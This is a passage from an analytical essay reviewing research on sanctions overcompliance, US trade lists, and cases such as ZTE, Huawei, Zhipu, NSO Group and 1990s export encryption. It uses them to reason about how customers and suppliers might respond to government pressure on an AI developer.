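How much a target loses depends on how many third parties stop dealing with it, which is k in the affordability rule. Governments increasingly rely on private companies to apply this pressure. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Economic Sanctions* that the number of sanctions programmes worldwide grew from about 200 to about 600 in the decade to 2023. About 80 percent of sanctions regimes restrict finance, travel or arms rather than restricting trade directly, but trade still suffers if banks, insurers and shippers withdraw.

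Early and Peterson (2024), in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, tested whether fear of American penalties contributes to this withdrawal. They measured how often and how severely the United States penalised sanctions violators, and compared this with trade between third countries and states under US sanctions from 2003 to 2015. More enforcement was associated with declines in that trade, even when the penalised party came from neither of the two trading countries. The declines were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance, but not necessarily large.

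The link between penalties and reduced trade is a correlation and may have other causes. The United States may punish violators most when it is also tightening the sanctions themselves, which would reduce trade anyway. Some of the lost trade may also have broken US rules, in which case the firms that stopped it were just complying. But a penalty on an unrelated company should make little difference to firms that are reacting only to their own legal position, so the result is reasonable evidence that caution spreads, though it doesn't show how much of the caution was excessive. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) found that penalties also reduced trade by American firms, which US sanctions bind directly.

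In *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, Peterson (2021) studied dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and concluded that sanctions have a "broad yet shrouded" ability to advance American aims. AI chips and models are also dual-use, so sellers' caution about such goods is a closer parallel to the AI case than total trade is.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, takes only about 15 to 20 public enforcement actions a year, so it needs other companies to notice them. In *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations*, Preble and Early analysed OFAC's penalties on 207 firms from 2010 to 2021. Penalties on the highest-profile firms averaged 5.2 times those on the lowest-profile ones among American firms, and more than 18 times among foreign firms. A firm counted as high-profile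 if it was large and publicly traded, appeared in the Fortune Global 500, or had a prominent brand, and the effect was strongest for firms that met all these conditions.

Preble and Early argue that OFAC is exploiting two habits of managers, who judge a risk by the examples they remember most easily and pay too little attention to how unlikely a loss is when it frightens them. On this account, a few enormous fines on famous companies deter more violations than many small ones. Famous companies may also commit larger violations, which would partly explain their larger fines. Whatever OFAC's reasons, compliance officers elsewhere see the largest fines fall on the companies they know best. A customer deciding whether to drop a targeted AI developer may likewise be thinking of one conspicuous punishment, with little idea of how likely it is to be punished itself.

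### What happens when a sanctioned person asks for a bank account

In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) posed as customers to test why firms turn customers away, which trade figures don't show. They sent more than 10,000 emails to law firms, accountants and company-formation agents around the world, asking for a shell company or a corporate bank account. Some emails used the names of six Russian officials under Magnitsky sanctions, which bar named individuals from the financial system. The researchers changed only the officials' middle initials, and an online search for any of the names immediately brought up the sanctions. Other emails used harmless Australian, British or New Zealand names.

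They did this once before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and again a few months after it began. They also compared countries with Magnitsky laws, such as the United States and EU members, to those without.

| Firms' location | Date | Replies to harmless names | Replies to sanctioned names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with Magnitsky laws | November 2019 to December 2020 | 24.4% | 22.5% |
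| Countries with Magnitsky laws | May 2022 | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Countries without them | November 2019 to December 2020 | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Countries without them | May 2022 | 37.0% | 22.7% |

Before the invasion, firms treated sanctioned customers almost the same as the others, even where the law required firms to refuse them. Afterwards, sanctioned customers got far fewer replies in both groups of countries, although the relevant laws hadn't changed. Most of the firms that avoided them didn't answer, and few wrote back to refuse.

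The comparison within each round is convincing because firms were randomly assigned a name. The two sets of firms were therefore alike on average, and any real difference in replies must come from the emails. The trade studies can't rule out other explanations this way. The comparison between rounds is weaker because the invasion was not randomly assigned. The harmless customers weren't Russian, so the drop in 2022 may partly reflect reluctance to deal with any Russian. The first round also had only a few hundred emails from sanctioned names in each group of countries, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

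Findley and colleagues conclude that the war mattered most, but that its effect was greater in countries with sanctions laws. Between the two rounds, the gap in replies widened by 14.4 percentage points in countries with the laws and by 13.2 points in countries without them. These figures support the first conclusion, but a difference of about one point is little evidence that the laws added anything.

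The experiment therefore found weak compliance in 2019 and 2020, when many firms were willing to deal with people they should have turned away. In 2022 it also found something like overcompliance, because firms in countries without Magnitsky laws avoided customers their own law allowed them to serve.

Even in May 2022, in countries with the laws, 3.3 percent of the emails from sanctioned names produced an offer that didn't require proper proof of identity. If each email has an independent 3.3 percent chance, a customer needs to send about 90 for a 95 percent chance of at least one such offer. With thousands of providers to contact, a customer could do that in an afternoon. But a government looking for a permissive supplier of advanced AI can approach only a few developers, so a low acceptance rate would protect a safety restriction much better than it protects the financial system.

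For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and used them to request accounts from all the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies had features suggesting corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked innocuous. The banks barely distinguished between them, if at all, and offering more money made little difference. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks follow routines without assessing each customer. Such a bank can overcomply and undercomply at once, by rejecting whole categories of legal business while accepting a suspicious company that falls outside those categories.

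### Why trade can collapse while most firms carry on

The experiments seem to contradict Early and Peterson, who found third parties backing away from sanctioned states in the years before 2016. One reason for the difference is that the experiments measure how many firms respond, while trade studies measure the value of trade. Suppose five large firms each handle 16 percent of a country's trade and 95 small firms handle the rest. If four of the large firms leave, the country loses 64 percent of its trade, although 96 of the 100 firms haven't changed anything. Large banks and traders also have more reason to leave than a small incorporation agent does, because they have more American business to protect.

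Attention probably matters too. Early and Peterson measured how firms responded to new penalties, and the response in the experiment appeared only after the invasion had put sanctions in the news. In both cases, firms reacted more to a visible event than to a long-standing law.

Firms under the same pressure can also respond in opposite ways. *The Impact of External Pressure on Companies' Responses to Sanctions* (Stępień, Early and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 610 medium-sized companies in Germany, Poland and the United States about the sanctions on Russia. Companies that felt more pressure from regulators, the public and business partners reported more compliance and overcompliance, but also more undercompliance. Companies that described themselves as compliant were often also looking for new opportunities, which Stępień and colleagues interpret as a search for legal ways around the sanctions.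 The companies were reporting their own conduct and had obvious reasons not to admit violations. Still, the results suggest that averages for trade or replies can hide a split between firms that withdraw and firms that see an opportunity.

### European companies in Iran, 2018

In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and began restoring secondary sanctions on foreign companies that did business there. The European Union, which still supported the agreement, extended its 1996 blocking statute in August to cover the restored sanctions. The statute forbade European companies to obey them without the European Commission's permission, and allowed companies to sue for losses the sanctions caused.

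Many large European companies left anyway. By May, the French oil company Total had spent less than €40 million on its contract to develop part of the South Pars gas field. It explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that Americans held more than 30 percent of its shares. The EU's trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Some of that fall came from Iran's recession, and much of it came from a drop in oil purchases, which Washington had expressly threatened to punish.

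Total wasn't being overcautious, though Verdier would class this as overcompliance. Like the bank in the earlier example, the company was weighing one piece of business against its access to the American financial system.

The blocking statute couldn't change that comparison much, because European penalties for obeying Washington were small beside the loss of the American market, and a company could usually say it had left for commercial reasons. The EU's Court of Justice tried to limit this excuse in a 2021 case. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, had ended its contracts with the Iranian bank Bank Melli. The court held that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons, but that if the evidence suggests it was obeying US sanctions, the company has to prove otherwise. It also told national courts to consider whether forcing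 the company to continue would cause it disproportionate losses.

In 2019, France, Germany and the United Kingdom also set up a company called INSTEX to settle trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

Being allowed to deal with a target therefore matters little to a company that could lose more elsewhere by doing so. If a court strikes down a measure against an AI developer, customers regain the right to buy from the developer, but those who fear losing their other government business may still stay away.

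### When a list makes states change their laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but it publishes lists of countries whose rules fall short. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of countries that criminalized terrorist financing. Market pressure can therefore make a state adopt a rule even when no government has ordered banks to leave.

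Listed countries also faced diplomatic pressure from the FATF's powerful members, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the banks caused. Passing a law against terrorist financing is also a fairly easy concession for most governments, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow the law. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by combining data on countries' financial rules from 1990 to 2015 with experiments on the firms that sell shell companies.

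For *Anonymous shell companies* (2017), Allred, Findley and colleagues emailed firms in 176 countries, asking them to set up companies anonymously. Firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, broke international standards significantly more often than firms in developing countries or tax havens. Some emails mentioned international law, penalties or norms of proper conduct, and firms in tax havens responded to the mention of international law. Tax havens have long been under outside pressure over financial secrecy, which may be why their firms took the rules more seriously.

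An AI developer could make a similarly shallow concession by signing an "all lawful uses" clause while its model kept refusing some requests the clause allows. Pressure towards more restriction could fail in the same way if a developer published a stricter policy and didn't enforce it.

### Why large firms can bear overcompliance better

Much of the cost of dealing with sanctions is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, screening software and compliance staff however many customers it has. If these cost $2 million a year, they take 10 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 million and 0.02 percent at one that earns $10 billion. The small company may find it cheaper to refuse a whole country or category of customer than to work out which dealings are legal. It also loses more by refusing, because a single customer may provide much of its income. Stępień and colleagues note that the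 EU's frequent changes to its Russia sanctions burdened small and medium-sized companies, but they surveyed only medium-sized ones and so couldn't compare them with large companies.

Larger targets are also less likely to lose business to overcompliance. If a bank has to spend $50,000 a year on checks to keep a risky client, it will keep one that earns it $500,000 but not one that earns it $20,000. By the same reasoning, a defence contractor might pay for legal advice on whether it can keep using a leading AI model, but drop a small developer's product. Overcompliance would then push business towards large developers, even when the government's complaint was about a large one.

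Enforcers have more reason to make examples of large firms. The large penalties that Preble and Early found for high-profile firms give well-known companies a motive to be extra careful, even though they can best afford the cost. Total was big enough to survive leaving Iran, but its size also came with American financing that it couldn't risk losing. A small European exporter with no American business had less to fear from Washington, as long as it could find a bank willing to handle the payments.

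### From sanctioned states to AI customers

Success rates for sanctions on states are weak evidence of how often an AI developer would give in. Pape attributes states' resistance partly to nationalism, which makes people willing to suffer for their country, and partly to rulers' ability to shift the harm onto their opponents or people without political power. A developer has neither advantage, because its investors can sell and its staff can leave. The disputes over labour and environmental rules that Drezner studied are a closer match because the US government wanted specific changes in how the other side regulated itself, but the targets were still governments.

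Sanctions also succeed more often when several governments impose them. By Morgan and colleagues' strict definition of success, sanctions by several countries succeeded in 51 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for sanctions by a single country. A developer that can still sell to other governments and their companies should therefore find it easier to resist pressure, though less so if most of its revenue comes from the country applying it.

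The behaviour of third parties is more comparable, though an AI developer's customers may find it easier to leave than European companies in Iran did. Total had to give up a gas project that it could not move elsewhere, while many companies can switch to another AI model within weeks and switch back later. This makes customers quicker to leave but the developer's loss less permanent. On the other hand, managers can remember OFAC's long record of fines, and no such record exists for companies that kept using an AI developer against the government's wishes.

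None of these studies measures k for AI customers. The closest evidence comes from the emails to firms in countries without Magnitsky laws, which could legally serve everyone who wrote to them. Sanctioned names got 3 percent fewer replies than harmless ones in 2019 and 2020, a gap that could easily be chance, and 39 percent fewer in May 2022. Ignoring a stranger's email is easier than dropping a product that employees already use, so the experiment is a better guide to a developer's new sales than to its existing contracts. But the developer in the affordability example gave up its restriction once k passed 3 percent. Even a tenth of the wartime response would have changed its decision, though the prewar response might not have.

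## What happened to companies placed on US trade lists

Researchers can follow a company's suppliers, accounts and patents for years after the United States puts it on a trade list. Most of this research concerns Chinese companies on the Entity List. The Commerce Department usually presumes that it will refuse licences for exports to these companies.

### What American suppliers did

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined US companies whose Chinese customers were placed on the Entity List or one of two related Commerce Department lists. It compared these companies, over the three years before and after each listing, with US companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

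The suppliers stopped selling to listed customers, as the government intended. But they also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships than usual with Chinese customers that weren't on any list, and began 60 to 68 percent fewer in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared unlisted customers would resell goods to listed companies or be listed themselves.

The treatment of companies on US trade lists is some of the clearest evidence of overcompliance in a technology market. But it shows how sellers choose their buyers, so it is a better guide to whether an AI developer would keep getting chips than to whether its customers would stay.

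The suppliers also lost money. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* reports that the share prices later recovered, so investors may have overreacted. But the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their staff by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison companies, and they had not found replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. A government that lists many companies therefore weakens the industry whose products give it leverage.

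### What happened to the listed companies

Listed companies shrank much more than their suppliers did. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 listed companies with similar unlisted ones and estimates that listing reduced revenue by an average of 58 percent over five years and employment by 33 percent. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, which suggests that companies got smaller without going bankrupt.

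These estimates are uncertain because listed companies are unusual. The United States picks them for their technology or their links to the Chinese military. Before listing, the companies in the study had about five times the revenue of the average unlisted company in the same industries. Albertson and colleagues matched them with unlisted companies that had more similar revenue, assets and profits. But companies with similar accounts may still differ in their military contracts, state subsidies or use of American technology.

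Missing data may also make listing look less damaging to companies than it is. Of 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, Albertson and colleagues found financial data for 660, and only 149 had enough data to study. Companies had to keep reporting for at least three years after they were listed, so the study excluded any that failed soon after listing.

Listing a company also affects the companies it is compared with. The gap between them overstates the listed company's losses if the comparison companies win its customers, and understates them if American suppliers avoid the comparison companies too, as Crosignani and colleagues found.

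Listed companies partly made up for the loss of American suppliers. According to Crosignani and colleagues, they added Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already supplied them also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold chipmaking machines to Chinese companies for years before its government restricted some of those sales. But the replacement components may have been worse, which would help explain why the listed companies' revenue fell so far.

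*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched companies on US trade lists with unlisted companies that had similar patent histories, and found that listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Losing those collaborators may have hurt these companies as much as losing access to American goods.

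Studies disagree about whether listed companies respond by investing more in research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending or in research intensity, which is research spending as a share of revenue. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimates that intensity rose by 16.58 percent the year after listing, with little or no benefit to innovation. Intensity is a misleading measure here because it can rise while spending falls. If a company's revenue falls by half and its research budget by a quarter, its research intensity rises by half.

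### Why ZTE conceded and Huawei rebuilt

ZTE and Huawei, China's two largest makers of telecommunications equipment, responded to American pressure in opposite ways. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and paid $892 million in penalties. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and imposed a denial order, which bans anyone from supplying a company with goods or technology subject to US export rules.

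ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then said he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, place $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior managers. It also accepted a compliance team that was chosen by the Commerce Department and would report to it for ten years. The department lifted the order in July.

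The United States added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, officially for violating US sanctions on Iran. Huawei had stockpiled components, owned the chip designer HiSilicon, and could still buy some American goods under temporary licences. Its revenue still grew in 2020. That year the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, which cut the company off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of its best chips. Revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, partly because Huawei had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand.

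| Year | ZTE's revenue (billion yuan) | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 109 | 604 |
| 2018 | 86 | 721 |
| 2019 | 91 | 859 |
| 2020 | 101 | 891 |
| 2021 | 115 | 637 |
| 2022 | 123 | 642 |
| 2023 | 124 | 704 |
| 2024 | 121 | 862 |

Huawei spent more than a fifth of its 2021 revenue on research and moved much of its supply chain to China. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Its revenue took until 2024 to nearly return to its 2020 level, and the recovery required a research budget that few companies could match.

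The timing of Huawei's losses fits the model in which a state's power grows fastest as it gains control of the last few substitutes. Restricting American suppliers did little visible damage to Huawei's total revenue while TSMC could still make the company's chips.

ZTE had less time and money than Huawei, which helps explain why the two companies chose differently. ZTE lost its American supplies at once and had less than a fifth of Huawei's revenue to fund replacements. Huawei had more than a year to prepare before the tighter chip rules took full effect.

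US demands on each company probably mattered at least as much. ZTE could satisfy the Commerce Department by paying, changing its management and letting outsiders check its exports. Huawei had nothing comparable to offer. As Crosignani and colleagues note, some governments feared that Chinese intelligence services could use its equipment for spying, and pointed to Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate. Huawei couldn't change those laws, so it might have stayed on the list even if it had paid a fine. Under the affordability rule, a concession is worth little if it barely lowers the chance of the penalty.

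Two cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive. ZTE's settlement also depended on a president who wanted a trade deal with China, so another company making the same offer might not have gotten a settlement.

### Section 889 and contractors' unrelated work

The settlement didn't end ZTE's problems in Washington. The Senate voted in June 2018 to restore the denial order. Congress dropped that provision from the final defence authorisation act for 2019 but included section 889. Trump signed the act a month after the Commerce Department let ZTE resume buying American goods.

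The first part of section 889 stops federal agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, which make radios and surveillance cameras. The second part, in force since August 2020, stops agencies from contracting with any company that uses this equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system. It applies even if the company uses the equipment only for work unrelated to the government. For example, a hotel chain that rents rooms to federal employees might have to replace any of these cameras in hotels where no federal employees stay.

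The government estimated that the second part would cost contractors more than $10 billion in the first year and about $2 billion a year after that. Much of this was the cost of finding out what equipment they had, though contractors only have to make a reasonable inquiry, not conduct an audit. These figures are forecasts from before the rule took effect, and they don't measure how much equipment contractors removed.

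A serious security argument supports such a broad ban. A compromised router can expose a contractor's whole network, including government data, no matter why the contractor bought the router. The same argument could apply to an AI system, but only if the system can reach that data.

Section 889 is the closest legal precedent for Hegseth's declaration that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. But section 889 is a statute, and it gave contractors two years' notice of its second part and allowed temporary waivers. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress was punishing it without a trial, and a federal court in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020. So the United States can make contractors drop a supplier completely, at least if Congress writes the ban and has a plausible security reason.

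### Zhipu after its listing

In January 2025 the United States added Zhipu (now Z.AI), a Beijing developer of large language models, to the Entity List. It said it did so because Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernisation, Malay Mail (2025) reported. In a statement translated by Geopolitechs, Zhipu replied that the decision "lacks factual basis" and predicted no substantial effect on its business.

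Being put on the Entity List doesn't seem to have deterred Zhipu's investors. Funds backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in the company within about two months, and Lau (2025), in *Zhipu, Not DeepSeek, Is OpenAI's Real Threat*, reported a valuation of 40 billion yuan after a funding round that year. In January 2026 Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong for about HK$4.35 billion, or $558 million. Its lawyers at Linklaters (2026) called this the world's first public offering by a large AI model developer. MiniMax, a Chinese rival that wasn't on the Entity List, raised only slightly more the next day.

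Zhipu's revenue was 312 million yuan in 2024 and 191 million in the first half of 2025, about four times as much as a year earlier. It also lost billions of yuan a year. Most of its customers were Chinese, so they had little to fear from American rules, and demand for AI was rising quickly everywhere. Zhipu might have grown faster without the listing, but it clearly didn't suffer anything like the average loss that Albertson and colleagues found.

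The listing had more effect on what Zhipu could buy. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that it limited the company's access to some American technology and suppliers. General export controls already kept the most advanced chips from Chinese developers. Zhipu turned partly to domestic hardware, and in January 2026 it released an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips. It also kept releasing its main GLM models, including GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 in 2025.

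After Zhipu, the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that develops large models, to the list in March 2025. It also added subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) urged Hegseth to put developers of large AI models on a separate Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies". The June 2026 edition of that list added companies in the AI sector, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026).

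### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it hasn't imported by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. Shortly before the new rule, Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe that it could use remotely, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

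The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The rule also covers companies from other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several linked sites.

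Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is secondary pressure, because the United States is threatening to deny data centres future chips in order to cut off their Chinese customers. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

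The first reported effects came within days. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same article reports that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its November release and that the rule could delay it into 2027.

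These reports come from unnamed people, and the longer delays are predictions. The rule also can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. One source partly blamed American developers' growing success in preventing distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Moonshot and Zhipu may be losing access to American chips and American models at the same time, which would make it hard to measure the effect of either loss.

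There are also signs that companies are adapting. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, had also been gaining users abroad.

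### Chinese companies in American courts

The Pentagon's list publicly labels a company as military and disqualifies it from certain government contracts and funding but, unlike the Entity List, doesn't control exports. Several companies have challenged the label in court.

Xiaomi had the most success in challenging its listing. The Pentagon added it to an earlier version of the list in January 2021, which would have forced American investors to sell their shares. The evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and an award its founder had received for building socialism. A federal judge found this evidence too weak and suspended the designation in March, and the Pentagon agreed in May to remove Xiaomi.

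Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, has waited much longer. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and a district court upheld the designation in July 2025. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (August 2026) that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to due process by making a final decision without first showing Hesai its unclassified evidence and letting it respond.

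The court reasoned that the list damages a company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for government contracts. Hesai didn't have to name a contract it had lost. The Pentagon argued that advance notice would help companies hide their ties to the Chinese state, but the court saw no sign of this danger for a publicly traded company that already knew it was under suspicion. The government could still act first and hear the company afterwards if it had a specific and urgent security reason.

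Even so, the court left Hesai's designation in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, and the Pentagon had already listed the company again in June 2026. Four days before the Hesai decision, the appeals court reversed part of a ruling against the drone maker DJI and sent the case back, but DJI stayed on the list (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

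A company can win in court and still get little immediate relief. Xiaomi's case ended within four months because the evidence against it was weak and the judge suspended the measure early. Hesai was still on the list more than two and a half years after its first designation.

### Whether listings change what companies do with their technology

ZTE changed its management and its export controls, but nobody asked it to limit what its equipment could do. The best evidence about product restrictions comes from Chinese surveillance companies. In October 2019 the United States listed the camera maker Hikvision and several AI developers, including SenseTime and Megvii, for helping the Chinese government repress Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It listed the spyware maker NSO Group in 2021, also because of how governments used its products.

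SenseTime sold its stake in a Xinjiang surveillance venture six months before it was listed, so the listing can't have caused the sale, although growing criticism abroad may have. Hikvision withdrew from contracts held by five Xinjiang subsidiaries, according to press reports in December 2024. The United States had by then listed those subsidiaries too, so the withdrawal looks more like a response to pressure. But it came five years after the first listing, when much of the surveillance system was in place and the contracts may have been worth less.

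No similar change is apparent at Zhipu. At an international summit in May 2024, eight months before its listing, it promised to publish a plan for managing severe risks from its models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave it a D in December 2024, an F in July 2025 and a D again in December 2025. The institute changed its criteria between editions, so the F may not reflect a change at Zhipu, but the grades after the listing were no better than the one before it.

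The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List over its alleged military work and didn't offer to remove it in return for better safety testing. The committee that manages the list can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the Federal Register (2025). Even a developer that met American demands would therefore need every agency on the committee to agree to its removal.

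Companies on the Commerce Department's Unverified List have a much clearer way to get removed. The list covers companies whose use of American goods the department hasn't been able to check, and the department removes them after a successful inspection. In October 2022 the department warned that it would move companies to the Entity List if their government kept blocking inspections. China then allowed more inspections, and in August 2023 the department removed 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List. Allowing an inspection is much easier than giving up a product or a customer, but the episode suggests that a listing is more likely to change behaviour if it comes with a specific demand and a believable promise of removal.

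The November chip rule applies based on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so Moonshot's data centres would still need a licence even if it adopted every safety restriction that American developers use. Moonshot has a reason to find other chips and may have less reason to use scarce computing power for safety tests, though nobody has yet reported that it has cut them.

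## Case histories of pressure on encryption, spyware, satellites, drones and law firms

Studies of listed companies follow their accounts for a few years but seldom show where their customers went. Five disputes over other products and services provide some of that information, and three began long enough ago to show what remained after the US government relaxed its rules. The government wanted to be able to break exported encryption, to reduce sales of spyware, satellites and armed drones to buyers it distrusted, and to keep law firms away from certain clients and causes.

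### Weak encryption for foreign customers

Until the end of 1996, US law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it without a licence was a crime, and the State Department rarely granted licences for ordinary commercial products. Products with short keys got approval quickly, which for web software meant secret keys of 40 bits and, as DigiCert explains, RSA keys of at most 512 bits. RSA lets a browser and a website agree on a secret key over an open network.

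A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find one used by Netscape's browser by trying the possibilities on about 120 computers.

Most American companies gave the government what it wanted. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in the US and a version with weak encryption abroad, but many Americans ended up with the weak version because it was easier to download. Lotus compromised by using 64-bit keys in the international edition of its Notes software but giving the US National Security Agency (NSA) access to 24 bits of each key. Those bits were encrypted so that the NSA could read them, which left the agency only 40 bits to guess.

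Other companies moved their encryption work outside the United States, where the export rules didn't apply. C2Net, a California company, had its encryption written abroad. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired two programmers who had already written a widely used encryption library there. Foreign buyers also had local suppliers. German banks used software from Brokat, a German company, to add strong encryption to American browsers that had only weak encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

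The survey counted products, not sales, so it can't show how much business American companies lost. But its results made it hard to argue that the rules kept strong encryption away from foreigners. In January 2000 the government let companies export most commercial encryption at any strength.

Software still supported the weak modes more than fifteen years after the rules ended. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains FREAK, an attack that researchers announced in March 2015. An attacker who controls part of the network intercepts a browser's request for ordinary RSA encryption and changes it into a request for the export version. The website sends back a 512-bit key, and because of a bug, the browser accepts it despite never having requested it. The attacker then factors the key, which by 2015 took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing power, and can read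 the traffic.

More than a third of websites with trusted certificates, including the NSA's public website, were vulnerable to the FREAK attack, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

Logjam followed two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. Many servers used the same large prime number, so an attacker could do most of the calculation once, in advance, and then break individual connections quickly. Doing this for a single prime was enough to attack 80 percent of the servers that still offered the export mode. Threatpost counts three attacks on leftover export modes within 364 days. All three were researchers' demonstrations, and it is unclear how often criminals or spies used the same flaws.

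The weak encryption modes survived because engineers had built them into shared standards and website operators left them on so that old browsers could still connect. An "all lawful uses" clause changes only a contract, so it leaves no comparable weakness behind. A developer that trained a separate model without its usual refusals would take a risk more like Netscape's, because someone could steal that model, or another customer could demand it, long after the first customer stopped needing it.

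### NSO Group and the spyware trade

NSO Group is an Israeli company whose Pegasus software can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and its Israeli rival Candiru on the Entity List. It said both had supplied foreign governments with tools those governments used against journalists, officials and activists. As with Zhipu, the department didn't say what NSO could change to get off the list.

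NSO's finances were already weak. Its revenue was about $243 million in 2020, down slightly from 2018, and it owed roughly $500 million. WhatsApp had been suing it since 2019. Within three weeks of the listing, the credit rating agency Moody's downgraded NSO's debt and warned that it might default. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris discussed buying NSO's technology but gave up after the White House objected. NSO's chief executive resigned that August, and the company cut about 100 of its 700 staff.

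NSO survived as a smaller company. During the WhatsApp trial in 2025, it disclosed losses of $9 million for 2023 and $12 million for 2024, and had only about $5 million left in the bank. It still spent $59 million on research in 2024. The listing contributed to the decline, but so did the debt and the lawsuits, and we can't separate their effects without a comparison company, which doesn't exist.

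NSO also changed whom it sold to, saying in 2022 that it would concentrate on NATO members. The Israeli government had probably made much of that decision already, because it licenses every export of Pegasus. In the month of the American listing, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its cyber companies could sell from 102 to 37. Israel wanted to repair its relations with Washington, so the listing may have restricted the whole Israeli industry more by prompting the government to limit exports than by limiting NSO's access to American technology.

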